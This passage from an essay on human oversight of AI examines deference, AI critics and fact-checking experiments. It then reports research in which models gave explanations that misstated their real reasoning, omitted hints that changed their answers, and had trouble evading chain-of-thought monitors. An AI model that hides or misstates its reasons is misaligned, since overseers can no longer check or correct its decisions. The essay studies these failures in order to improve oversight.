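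Jain and colleagues read the earlier research as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. A person asked to endorse an AI's plan is in the judge's position, since the AI knows things she doesn't. But she may not have anything like the story, an agreed text that somebody can use to check each side's quotations.

AI critics have also had mixed results. CriticGPT, an OpenAI system for finding mistakes in a model's work, did better than individual people. But according to Jain and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone.

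The best kind of help also changed with practice. Jain and colleagues ran another round with the same pool of people, who had by then done more fact-checking. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations and search results no longer gave them a significant advantage on the hardest sentences. They did significantly worse when shown everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, than with no help. An explanation tested on beginners could therefore harm the judgement of experienced endorsers.

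But people don't always defer. Even with the full explanation, they rejected about one in seven of the fact-checker's correct verdicts, and the patients in Bean's experiment often dropped correct suggestions. Experts don't always defer either. Bean and colleagues cite research in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI. In the Consent-GPT study, participants rated their trust in medical advice at 8.4 out of 10 for doctors and 4.1 for a specialised medical AI.

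So deference is a real risk when an AI presents its conclusion with its reasons, but people currently also reject a lot of good advice. None of these experiments lasted long enough, or used a reliable enough AI, to test the more worrying prediction that people will stop judging for themselves once an AI is right 99% of the time.

The fact-checking results also show that there may be little room for useful endorsement. On the 1,638 sentences where the fact-checker was more confident, it was right about 92% of the time, while a majority vote of the human judges was right about 82% of the time (both figures are calculated from the published totals). Letting people overrule it there would have made the results worse. Jain and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 91.3%, by accepting the AI's verdict on those sentences and, for the other 280, using the votes of people who had been shown the evidence.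 People therefore made the final judgement in about 15% of cases, where the AI was weakest, whereas an endorsement standard would require their judgement where it is strongest.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. This would happen if someone had to approve verdicts that she judges less accurately than the AI does, and was then blamed for any that turned out to be wrong.

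### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

All these experiments test what people do with the AI's explanation, without checking the explanation itself. The explanation may also misdescribe how the AI reached its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method it described would have worked, but the model had used a different one. Doctors can do something similar when they justify an intuitive diagnosis afterwards.

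Unfaithful explanations can also hide bad reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models on questions with added hints about the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint.

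*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models have much more trouble hiding their reasons when a problem is too hard for them to solve without writing the reasoning out. This finding applies to the reasoning a model writes for itself as it works. The finished explanation that an endorser reads could still leave out most of that reasoning.

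How much the real reasons matter depends on what the approval is for. The woman with gallstones can authorise her operation without knowing her surgeon's real reasons, but informed oversight fails if the overseer has only plausible reasons in place of the AI's real ones.

Testing whether the endorser understands an explanation won't reveal that the AI gave a reason other than its real one. Suppose an AI proposes closing two ambulance stations because they are expensive, but it actually chose them because its traffic data wrongly show a new road nearby. The official asked to endorse the plan can confirm the costs and accurately explain the stated reasoning, but nothing in that reasoning would lead her to check the road. She would be more likely to find the error if she also had the traffic data and a map, just as the fact-checkers had quotations from real web pages. Such evidence is worth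 checking whatever the AI's reasons were.

### What an AI explainer can do that a doctor can't

A surgeon has ten minutes to explain an operation and may forget by the afternoon which patient looked puzzled. An AI could spend hours with one endorser over several weeks, and the trial in Turkey suggests that being able to ask an AI questions can improve comprehension. It could also do something like teach-back before every decision at almost no cost. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that the multiple-choice questions GPT-4 wrote to test people's understanding of cancer trials agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. Someone other than the AI would still have to choose what the questions cover.

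Developers can also test explanations in a way that no hospital could. They can have the AI explain good and bad decisions whose results they already know, then count how often people approve each kind. An explainer that wins approval for 95% of good decisions and 87% of bad ones is persuasive but barely helps people judge. One that wins 80% and 30% is much more useful, although fewer people approve overall. If developers rewarded the difference between the two rates instead of total approval, training would favour explanations that help people tell good decisions from bad.

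This would need real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted where real people would go wrong. This would also cover only decisions that somebody can eventually check, and explanations that help with those might not help with harder decisions.

An endorser can also have a second AI review every plan the first one proposes, whereas few patients get a second opinion on every decision. If the second AI has access to the evidence, it could check for omitted options, like the ibuprofen in Neil McCulloch's case. Judging by the fact-checking experiment, it would probably help more by showing the endorser something she can check, such as the missing option and the evidence for it, than by arguing that she should reject the plan.
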